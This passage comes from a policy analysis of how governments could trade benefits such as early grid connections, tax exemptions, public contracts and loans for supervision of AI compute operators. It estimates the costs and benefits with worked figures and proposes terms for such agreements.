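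A state can avoid most of this dispute by attaching new conditions to future purchases. Operators replace their chips every few years, and Washington State relied on this cycle when it narrowed its tax exemption in 2026. TechRadar's *'A self-inflicted hit'* explains that existing sites there lost the tax break on replacement equipment, while new sites kept theirs. A state could restore the replacement exemption for operators that accept supervision. The offer would reach old data centers as well as new ones, and the state could withdraw it before the next generation of chips arrived.

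Each state would still have to compete with the others. About 37 states offer a tax break of this kind, so an operator that disliked the terms in Texas could put its next building in a state that required only that it create jobs.

### Senator Warner's bill

A federal tax condition would apply in every state. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026) in July. It would stop AI data centers from using bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in its first year of use. Buildings with a gold or platinum certificate under LEED, a private rating system for green buildings, would be exempt.

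Bonus depreciation mainly changes when a company pays its tax. Suppose an operator buys $1 billion of chips. At the 21 percent corporate rate, deducting that cost eventually saves it $210 million, with or without the bonus. The bonus moves the whole saving into the first year instead of spreading it over six. For a company that would otherwise borrow at 8 percent, getting the saving earlier is worth about $26 million. A specialist cloud company with no taxable profit would gain much less.

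The bill also requires disclosure, but not as a condition of the tax benefit. Every data center that needs 25 megawatts or more would have to report its water, electricity, emissions and backup power each year, even if its owner never claimed the deduction. A company that knowingly failed to report could owe up to $100,000 a day. The bill would override confidentiality agreements that operators use to keep this information from the public.

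None of these reports would cover customers, chips or AI models. But Congress could replace the green-building certificate with one from an AI supervisor and keep most of the tax provision. The deduction normally goes to the company that owns the chips, so this would avoid the problem that landlords cause with grid connections.

Opponents include the Tax Foundation, a think tank that warns the bill would complicate the tax code and perhaps drive AI investment overseas. Some Democrats want to go further than Warner. A white paper by Senator Ron Wyden, which the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published in August, proposes removing existing tax incentives for data centers. If Congress did this without exceptions, it would raise revenue but have no tax relief left to exchange for supervision. Warner's bill will expire with the current Congress in January, so he would need to reintroduce it.

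### Selling computing to the government

Cloud companies already let outsiders assess their security so they can sell to the government. Federal agencies normally choose commercial cloud services authorized under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which began in 2011.

In the traditional process, the cloud company describes its security, including who can log in and how it encrypts data. An independent assessor, whom the company pays, tests whether the description is true. An agency then reviews the results and authorizes the service, and other agencies can rely on the same file. The company must keep scanning for weaknesses, and an assessor returns every year. An agency that loses confidence in the service can withdraw its authorization.

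This is a true exchange, because a company that doesn't want government customers can ignore the program. It also lasts as long as the company wants to sell to agencies, because it needs authorization throughout. But the assessment covers only the system that agencies use. Amazon and Microsoft run separate cloud regions for government customers, so an assessor who tests one learns nothing about a cluster elsewhere that a private developer is using to train a model. Agencies want to protect their own data, so they have little reason to ask about the rest of the business.

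Congress has sometimes attached wider conditions to public contracts. In 2018 it barred agencies from contracting with companies that use certain equipment from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, even if they use it only for work unrelated to the government. Congress could likewise require agencies to buy computing and AI models only from companies that admit examiners to all their large clusters. This condition would cover developers that build data centers for their own use, if they wanted to sell models to the government.

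A president would have trouble doing this alone. Several federal appeals courts blocked President Biden's order that contractors' employees be vaccinated against Covid-19, because they thought it exceeded his authority over purchasing. A later president could also cancel such an order, as President Trump did in January 2025 when he revoked a 1965 executive order that imposed broad antidiscrimination duties on federal contractors, including reviews of their employment records.

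### Whether an operator needs an emergency lender

A bank needs access to central-bank loans because its depositors can withdraw their money faster than it can sell its assets. In March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a day and tried to take out about $100 billion more the next morning.

A compute operator has no depositors. Its lenders agreed in advance when it must repay them, and a customer with a three-year contract can't demand last year's rent back. An operator can still run out of money, but it usually has more warning than a bank does.

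CoreWeave, the specialist AI cloud, is the clearest current example. *CoreWeave Faces a $10 Billion Debt Wall as Nvidia Rethinks Its Backing* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company must repay almost $11 billion in 2027. In the third quarter of 2026, its interest expense was $846 million, more than twice its adjusted operating income. Late in November, the price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implied a more than 70 percent chance of default within five years, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*. Such prices tend to overstate the chance of default because sellers also charge for bearing the risk.

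Yet CoreWeave could still borrow. One of its existing bonds yielded 18 percent, while its bankers were discussing a new $4.5 billion loan at 7 to 7.5 percent. The new loan would be secured by chips for Meta and repaid partly through a contract with Meta. Private lenders were therefore willing to lend against good collateral, as a central bank does for a bank. They were less sure that the rest of the business could pay its debts, and an emergency loan would only add to those debts.

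The failure of a large tenant would be more like a banking crisis. Suppose an operator borrows to build a site for one developer. It owes its lenders $1.6 billion a year, and the developer pays it $2 billion a year in rent. If the developer collapses, the operator must find another tenant before its next loan payment is due. Other operators may have lost the same customer, and rents would fall as they all offered their chips at once. Lenders that seized the chips would then have to sell them at a low price.

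These companies are closely connected. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz cites International Monetary Fund figures on 14 AI deals since 2023. The deals involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, and depended on $1.4 trillion of promised revenue.

A bankruptcy court can keep a data center running while creditors argue over who owns it, whereas a bank's customers need their money at once. An AI supervisor would worry more that a failing operator might dismiss its security staff or sell its chips to an unsuitable buyer. A small loan to keep the guards and engineers at work could prevent this without rescuing the shareholders.

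### The dispute over a backstop

In early November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a government "backstop" for the company's building plans. AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) quotes her saying that federal loan guarantees would "really drop the cost of the financing". If a guarantee cut the interest rate on $10 billion of debt from 9 percent to 5 percent, the borrower would save $400 million a year, and offering that saving would give a supervisor more bargaining power than most other benefits would.

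Friar withdrew the idea the same day. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout because the country had at least five major developers, and if one failed, others could replace it (Dataconomy, 2025). Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers. But Tom's Hardware (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had also proposed extending federal manufacturing incentives to AI data centers. Officials then told Bloomberg that they were not considering a backstop (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025)).

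*Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) argues that the comparison with banks fails because failure is normal in Silicon Valley and no technology company is too big to fail. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) instead compares AI companies with the railroads of the 19th century. The government took on much of the risk of building the lines while the owners kept the profits, and Congress had to deal with the companies' conduct afterward. Brookings argues that the government should set its expectations first, including fair access for competitors.

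Since then, public credit has gone mainly to businesses around the data centers:

- In July 2026 the Energy Department approved a $3.26 billion loan for about 100 transmission projects in Texas, according to Patteson (2026), in *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*.
- Japan has approved state loans for three huge gas plants that should supply AI data centers, as part of a trade deal that lets the US president choose the projects (Mint's *How a trade deal With Japan could change the face of US*).
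- In September the Defense Department was discussing a loan of about $5 billion to Fluidstack, a specialist AI cloud, to strengthen the American supply of data center parts.

The Fluidstack loan would come closest to an exchange with a compute operator. ifeng's *AI烧钱烧到五角大楼坐不住，50亿美元加码基础设施* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the office involved will be able to provide more than $200 billion over the next few years and can sometimes take shares in return. Nothing in the reported terms would let officials see who rents Fluidstack's chips.

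Owning shares wouldn't necessarily help either. When the government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Trump has since suggested taking a stake in Nvidia, according to Horowitz. A government that owned part of a compute operator would also profit from its growth, which might make officials reluctant to slow it down.

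A loan can carry much stronger terms. When Congress guaranteed loans to the carmaker Chrysler in 1979, it gave a federal board the right to inspect the company's books for as long as the guarantees lasted. Chrysler repaid the loans early, in 1983, which ended that right. An AI supervisor whose powers depended on a loan would likewise lose them if the operator recovered quickly and repaid it early.

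Private guarantees may also make public ones unnecessary. Horowitz reports that Nvidia has disclosed guarantees of up to $118 billion, and SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) describes a guarantee the company was considering. By late November, though, Nvidia's interim chief was promising a "very strong look" at future financing. If private support shrinks, operators will have more reason to accept examiners in exchange for public credit.

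### Rescue promises and risk

A company that expects a rescue can take risks it would otherwise avoid, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose an operator considers a new site with an even chance of earning $500 million or losing $600 million. On average it would lose $50 million, so it should not build. If the government covers losses beyond the first $100 million, the operator would gain $200 million on average, so it builds.

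Critics on both the right and the left oppose such promises. Horowitz, a conservative, thinks Washington is repeating the mistakes of 2008. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, borrow a distinction between overt bailouts, such as loans and guarantees, and covert ones, such as tax relief or looser rules. They classed BAAJA as a covert bailout before the House voted on it. That label is debatable, because the bill also directed FERC to write rules protecting other customers from data centers' electricity costs. Still, covert help tends to come without conditions, because its supporters don't admit it's a rescue.

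Bank supervision exists partly to contain this danger. A central bank asks for collateral worth more than the loan. Capital rules make shareholders bear the first losses, and examiners look for reckless lending before it causes a failure. Weak supervision can make the promise very expensive. In the early 1980s Congress raised the deposit insurance limit for savings institutions and let them make riskier investments, while regulators relaxed their capital requirements. The failures that followed cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

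Public credit for compute operators would therefore need financial examiners. To judge whether the rent would keep coming, they would have to read the largest rental contracts, which would show them who the main customers were and how many chips each rented. But they would have no financial reason to ask what those customers were training. Cheaper credit would also help operators build more clusters, including the kind that made officials want supervision.

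The government's roles as lender and supervisor could conflict in an emergency. If a supervisor ordered an operator to stop a dangerous workload, the operator might lose the rental income it needed to repay the Treasury. Congress could give lending and AI supervision to separate agencies, but a president who had to settle a dispute between them would still know how much public money was at stake.

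## Comparing the benefits and writing terms that last

An operator that receives any of these offers will compare it with what it could do without the government's help. It has a reason to accept supervision if the expected value of the benefit, less the cost of supervision, exceeds the value of its outside option:

*pB* − *C* > *O*

*B* is what the benefit would be worth to the operator if the government delivered it in full, and *p* is the chance that it will. *C* is the total cost of supervision, including fees, staff time, delays and customers who leave. *O* is what the operator could gain by refusing the offer and, for example, building its own power plant. All these amounts are measured against the same starting point, in which the operator refuses the offer and waits its turn for a grid connection, so *O* is never less than zero.

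In the 1970s banks left the Federal Reserve because the cost of membership (*C*) rose while the benefit (*B*) stayed about the same. A government can also lose an operator if the operator doubts it will receive the benefit (a low *p*). If an operator sees only a 50 percent chance of getting a $2 billion benefit, the offer is worth $1 billion to it. The government could double that value without increasing the benefit by making its promise reliable.

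### A one-gigawatt site in the United States

Suppose a company plans a US site with one gigawatt of servers, and the government offers to connect the site to the grid a year early. Estimates of what that year is worth range from less than $1 billion to $50 billion, partly because they are for different kinds of company.

CRA's *The economics behind data center growth* (2025) calculates that an operator would have to save about $450 per kilowatt on energy to justify a year's delay, or $450 million for a gigawatt. But CRA assumes a data center costs $12 million per megawatt, and AI sites now cost several times that. *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma*, by occamedge, uses public leases to estimate that a year's delay would postpone about $1.8 billion in rent for a landlord. Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* cites a cost of $14.2 million for a month's delay at a 60-megawatt site,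 which comes to $2.8 billion a year for a gigawatt.

An AI cloud has more to lose. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) puts its revenue at $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. Accenture's *The new playbook to energize AI data center development* (2026) gives a similar estimate of more than $1 billion for 100 megawatts. OpenAI's own figures for 2025, published in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), work out at about $10.5 billion per gigawatt.

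Customers pay far more when they need a lot of computing power at short notice. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) estimates the price at up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year. The estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data to the industry. The price may not last, because some of these contracts let the customer cancel with 90 days' notice.

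That revenue has to cover the cost of the servers, which the research group Epoch AI estimates at $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, including a yearly share of the cost of the chips and buildings. An extra year would bring in $1.5 billion of profit if rents were $10 billion, and $41.5 billion if they were $50 billion. But if the operator had to replace the chips every three years, the site would cost about $13 billion a year and lose money at ordinary rents, so opening it sooner would be worth nothing.

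The tax exemption is easier to value. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the computing hardware for a gigawatt at $30 billion. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports newer figures from the chairman of Foxconn, which builds AI servers, of 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, or $32 billion. An exemption from Texas's 6.25 percent sales tax would save about $2 billion on that hardware. An operator that could get the same exemption in another state without supervision would gain nothing extra from it.

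The remaining numbers are assumptions. A liability cap might save $9.5 million a year if Congress first made operators liable for their customers' models, but almost nothing under current law. Export access has no value for a site in Texas, but a company that also ships 10,000 chips abroad each year might avoid losing $43 million in rent on each shipment.

The low case combines low benefits with high costs, and the high case does the reverse. The low case assumes 20 examiners at $300,000 each and 50 of the operator's own employees at $400,000 each. It also assumes that the operator loses one day's rent a year to examinations and pauses, and 5 percent of its rent because some customers leave. The high case assumes five examiners, ten employees and no lost rent.

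| Over ten years, in billions of dollars | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power a year earlier | 1.5 | 41.5 | Analysts' rents less Epoch AI's costs |
| Tax exemption | 0 | 2.0 | Foxconn's hardware costs, Texas tax rate |
| Liability cap | Almost 0 | 0.1 | Assumption |
| Export access | 0 | 0.4 | Assumption |
| **Total benefit** | **1.5** | **44.0** | |
| Supervisory fees | 0.06 | 0.02 | Assumption |
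| Staff time | 0.20 | 0.04 | Assumption |
| Delays and pauses | 0.27 | 0 | Assumption |
| Customers lost | 5.0 | 0 | Assumption |
| **Total cost** | **5.5** | **0.06** | |

In the low case the operator refuses, even if it trusts the government completely and its only alternative is to wait. It refuses because of the assumption about customers. Without that assumption, supervision would cost about $0.5 billion and bring $1.5 billion in benefits. The operator could afford to lose about 1 percent of its rent each year, but not 5 percent. Nobody can know the true figure before a program starts, though an operator should be able to replace lost customers quickly while computing power is scarce.

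In the high case, supervision costs almost nothing compared with the benefit, but high rents also make the outside option valuable. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the cost of a power plant for an isolated one-gigawatt site at about $5 billion. If the plant could start on the same day as the early grid connection, the operator would earn the same $41.5 billion and have $36.5 billion left after paying for the plant. It would then accept the government's offer only if it saw at least an 83 percent chance of getting the benefits.

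The $5 billion is uncertain. Rabobank estimates that on-site power costs $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, compared with $90 to $95 for grid alternatives. On Epoch AI's assumptions, a site like this uses about 7 million megawatt-hours a year, so the difference could be $35 million to $530 million a year. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* suggests a larger gap. A typical building without chips costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt, but the chief executive of the developer Crusoe says his cost $19.2 billion, including gas plants. If the extra cost is about $9 billion, a 74 percent chance would be enough for the operator to accept.

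Time matters much more. If the power plant starts six months after the early grid connection would have, the operator loses half of the extra year and the value of its outside option falls to about $16 billion. It would then accept the government's offer at a 36 percent chance. So the result in the high case depends on how quickly the operator could get its own plant. The high price of computing power doesn't settle it, because an operator with its own plant earns that price too.

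Rabobank's figures range from 90 days for fuel cells to between three and seven years for the largest gas turbines, and Pandey and colleagues warn that an air pollution permit can take a year or more even in Texas. xAI reduced this problem by putting the power plant for a Memphis data center just across the border in Mississippi, where temporary turbines could run for up to 12 months without an air permit.

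Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of firm orders for on-site power for AI, but expect it to supply only about 3 gigawatts of working US data centers by the end of 2026. The size of these orders implies that companies think getting power a few years earlier is worth at least $5 billion per gigawatt. Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are all using or planning on-site power, so many of the companies that supervisors would most want to examine have this outside option.

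Tax relief can't make up for a slow grid connection. At the highest rents, the whole $2 billion exemption is worth less than getting power three weeks earlier.

### A foreign site and a small AI cloud

For a foreign site, the main benefit is access to American chips. Suppose an operator in Malaysia wants 500 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, and BIS offers to drop a three-month license review in return for site visits and customer records. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, skipping the review would save the operator about $156 million in rental income. Assuming supervision cost $10 million, the operator should accept even if it saw only a 7 percent chance of getting the benefit. The benefit is smaller when the ordinary wait is shorter. If a license usually took two weeks, the benefit would be worth $24 million, and the operator would want at least a 42 percent chance of getting it.

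The operator's alternative is to buy Chinese chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* reports that Huawei's CloudMatrix384 system costs about $8 million and has nearly twice the raw speed of one of these Nvidia racks. The operator would need a little over 250 of the Huawei systems, for roughly $2 billion. However, they use much more electricity, and BIS has warned that using certain Chinese chips could break American law.

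The larger supervisory team in the example above would be too expensive for a small AI cloud. A cloud with 20 megawatts of servers and rent of $240 million a year would gain about $70 million from getting power a year earlier, based on Epoch AI's cost figures. The team and the operator's own staff would together cost $26 million a year, which is more than a tenth of the small cloud's rent but only about 0.2 percent of a one-gigawatt site's. The small cloud would therefore refuse supervision unless supervisors scaled the work to its size. With one examiner and two employees, its ten-year cost would fall to $11 million.

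Supervisors can't ignore such a company, because twenty megawatts can run and cool about 14,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about seven months.

### How the benefits compare with a bank's

The table compares three bank privileges with the benefits a government could offer compute operators. The "riskiest operators" are the banks most likely to fail and the compute operators that run the largest clusters for frontier models.

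| Benefit | How long it lasts | Can officials withdraw it safely? | Does the supervisor control it? | Can government deny it to firms that refuse? | Do the riskiest operators want it? | Related to the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit insurance | Continues | Rarely, depositors may panic | Yes, at the FDIC | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Central-bank lending | Continues | Only if the bank has enough cash | Yes, at the Federal Reserve | Yes | Yes | Yes |
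| Master account | Continues | Probably, if a partner bank takes over | Yes, at the Federal Reserve | Yes | Some do | Partly |
| Export permission | Recurs with each shipment | Yes | No, BIS does | Yes | If they build abroad | Yes |
| Priority in buying chips | Recurs with each generation | Yes | No | Yes, under a new law | Not much | Yes |
| Faster grid connection | Given once per stage | Only for later stages | No, utilities do | Partly, they can build power plants | Yes | Weakly |
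| Federal land | Lasts as long as the lease | Not easily once the site is running | No, the agency that owns the land does | Yes | Some do | Yes |
| Exception from a building ban | Given once | Only before construction | No, states and towns do | While the ban lasts | Yes | Depends on the reasons for the ban |
| Liability cap | Continues | Yes, for future accidents | Only if Congress says so | Yes | Mostly developers | Yes |
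| Relief from state law | Continues | Yes, if states can enforce their laws again | No | Not in current bills | Mostly developers | Yes |
| Tax exemption | Recurs when chips wear out | Yes | No, tax officials do | Yes, but other states offer it | Not much | No |
| Public contracts | Continues | Yes, with time to switch supplier | No, the buying agencies do | Yes | If they sell to government | Partly |
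| Public credit | Lasts until repayment | Not if the operator is short of cash | No | Yes | Financially weak ones do | Weakly |

The main advantages of the bank privileges are that they last as long as the bank operates and that a bank supervisor usually controls at least one of them. But withdrawing them can hurt the bank's customers. Withdrawing export permission or tax relief on new chips does less harm to customers, because machines already in the data center keep running.

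Officials with no responsibility for AI safety control many of the public benefits for compute operators. A national certificate from the AI supervisor would work better for tax relief than for a grid connection, because a tax office could check the certificate in minutes, while a connection requires years of work by a utility.

Texas recently showed how a government can withhold a benefit from companies that don't cooperate. A newsletter from Keel Infra reports that only 28 of 377 companies answered an earlier state survey. On 3 August the governor ordered projects to document their owners, power, water use, tax incentives and effects on the community before they could advance toward a grid connection. By then the state's grid operator was tracking connection requests for about 474 gigawatts. Making a place in the queue depend on answers should work better than just asking for them. But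 the grid operator also suspended its study of the queue, so the companies that had answered had to wait too. An AI supervisor should be able to hold back one operator without stopping the others.

Some benefits attract the wrong companies. Public credit appeals most to an operator that can't borrow elsewhere, while a developer with a dangerous model could ignore the offer if it is profitable and has excellent credit.

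### After the benefit arrives

The offer of a grid connection stops being a reason to cooperate once an operator has the connection. The operator has a financial reason to cooperate only while the value of what it could still lose, multiplied by the chance that the supervisor would take it away, exceeds the cost of cooperating. Suppose getting its next 200 megawatts a year earlier is worth $700 million to the operator, and cooperating costs $26 million a year in fees and staff time. A 4 percent chance of losing the earlier date is an expected loss of $28 million, which is more than the cost of cooperating for a year.

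That leverage lasts only until the site is complete. The sites that Epoch AI tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of total power. If a supervisor released the power more slowly than the operator could install chips, the delay would push the operator toward gas turbines.

The government's bargaining power can also grow after construction. An operator that has spent $44 billion on a site can't move it, so officials may be tempted to add demands that weren't in the agreement. Operators know this and will value the offer less from the start, which lowers *p*, so a lasting agreement has to limit the government as well as the operator.

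An operator also has little to fear from a penalty too drastic to use, as the early comptrollers found with banks. Tarullo describes the milder penalties that Congress added later, which hurt a bank but let its customers keep their accounts. In 1966 Congress gave the banking agencies power to order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and in 1978 it added fines. A bank with a low rating now also pays a higher deposit insurance premium and must seek approval for new directors and senior managers.

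### Terms for an agreement

An agreement should first define the purpose of supervision. Tarullo points out that Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks, which makes it hard to judge whether they have failed. An agreement with a compute operator could list a few harms to prevent, such as the theft of model weights, hidden training runs and rentals to customers barred by law.

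The main terms for the one-gigawatt site might read as follows:

1. Examiners visit the site and test its security and customer checks before the operator receives any benefit. They must decide within 120 days, and the operator can ask a court to enforce the deadline.
2. The utility connects the site in five stages of 200 megawatts, as fast as the operator can install chips. Before each new stage, the operator must fix the serious problems examiners have found.
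3. The agreement lasts five years. Renewal requires a fresh examination and brings tax relief on the next generation of chips.
4. Penalties rise in steps. A written finding with a deadline comes first, then a higher fee, then a delay to the next stage or a ban on new large customers, and finally the loss of tax relief. Existing customers keep their service at every step, except in an emergency that the law defines.
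5. The operator may leave with a year's notice, but it must repay the tax relief for the remaining years. It provides a financial guarantee for this at the start.
6. Examiners read sensitive contracts and security plans on the operator's premises and take away only their findings. They may not share secrets with competitors, and the operator tells its customers in their contracts what examiners can see.
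7. The government may not add unrelated demands during the five years. If it stops providing the benefit without a breach, the operator's extra duties end. If it stops examining, the benefit ends.

The fifth term gives the operator a reason to stay after its site is complete. If it received $2 billion of tax relief in exchange for five years of supervision and left after two, it would owe $1.2 billion. Staying for the other three years would cost it about $78 million in fees and staff time. Without the guarantee, a company set up to own a single site could leave and declare bankruptcy instead of repaying.

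The repayment shouldn't be so large that it prevents an operator from leaving an unreasonable supervisor. An independent panel could reduce it if examiners had broken the agreement, such as by leaking a customer's plans.

The last term is meant to prevent a repeat of 2025, when the offer of federal land remained after the AI conditions attached to it ended. Congress would have to write the link between benefits and conditions into law.

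Some penalties should also be automatic. After the savings and loan failures of the 1980s, Congress required bank supervisors to take certain steps as a bank's capital fell. The law could likewise block the next stage of power for any operator that refused entry to examiners twice. Officials then couldn't delay the penalty to avoid an argument with a company like Amazon.

### Signs that the exchange is failing

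The clearest warning sign is that operators receive a benefit before the supervisor examines them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had this flaw. A supervisor could publish how many megawatts each operator received before its first examination, and that number should be zero.

A supervisor that never withholds anything is harder to judge. Every operator may be complying because the threat works, or operators may have stopped believing it. Outsiders could tell which if the supervisor published the number of serious findings that operators had left unfixed past the deadline. A high number with no delayed stages would mean that operators no longer believed the threat.

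Supervision can also protect established companies from new ones. The Civil Aeronautics Board regulated American airlines for 40 years without letting a new company join the major national carriers, though dozens applied. Amazon could absorb the cost of a slow application much more easily than the 20-megawatt cloud operator. Congress could scale fees to an operator's size, set the same deadline for every applicant and reserve some early grid capacity for newcomers. It should also track whether new applicants wait longer than existing operators.

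Finally, supervisors may start to promote the industry. The Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI agency that also handed out electricity and tax relief would face similar pressure, because ministers and governors would praise it for new data centers. If its budget came from fees that grew with the industry, it would also have a financial interest in that growth. Congress could set the budget separately and leave attracting investment to another department.

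Examiners may come to see things as the companies do. Wills recommends moving them to a different company at least every five years and making them wait several years before they take a job at a company they supervised. He also favors examining the same issue at several companies at once, which would make it obvious if one team had become too lenient.

### The case for a plain legal duty

Congress could avoid most of this by requiring every operator above a certain size to accept supervision. Tarullo gives two main reasons for regulating banks: the moral hazard that public support creates, and the losses that a failing bank causes to outsiders. Only the first depends on public benefits. For AI operators, the reason is mostly the second, and giving them cheap credit or a liability cap would add moral hazard to an industry that now has less of it than banking does.

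A legal duty would cover the companies an exchange is most likely to miss. An operator with its own gas turbines can ignore an offer of grid power, but a law that applied to its cluster would still bind it. Moving abroad would only partly help it avoid supervision, because it would still need American chips, and BIS could make inspections a condition of shipping them.

Having examiners at every large American operator would also reduce the largest cost in the low case, which is lost customers. Customers who dislike examiners can move to a competitor if only some operators have them, but if every large American operator does, they have to go abroad or divide their work among small clouds. If no customers left, the annual cost in the example would fall from about $550 million to $53 million, at no expense to the government.

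The penalty would still have to exceed what the operator expects to lose from supervision. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $1 million a day for withholding records would come to $365 million a year for this operator. If it expected supervision to cost $550 million a year, it might rather pay the fine, but if it expected a cost of $53 million, it would let the examiners in. A fixed fine would also burden a small cloud company much more than Google, so it would make sense to set penalties as a share of revenue.

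Supporters of an exchange can reply that fines work badly when supervisors worry about something they can't yet prove is a violation. Under an exchange, an operator waiting for its next 200 megawatts of power has a reason to fix the problem anyway. Congress could recreate some of this pressure with a license that operators must update before each large expansion, as banks need approval for mergers. But the license would give operators only permission to grow, which they had before the law passed, so they would have a strong reason to ask the next Congress to repeal the requirement.
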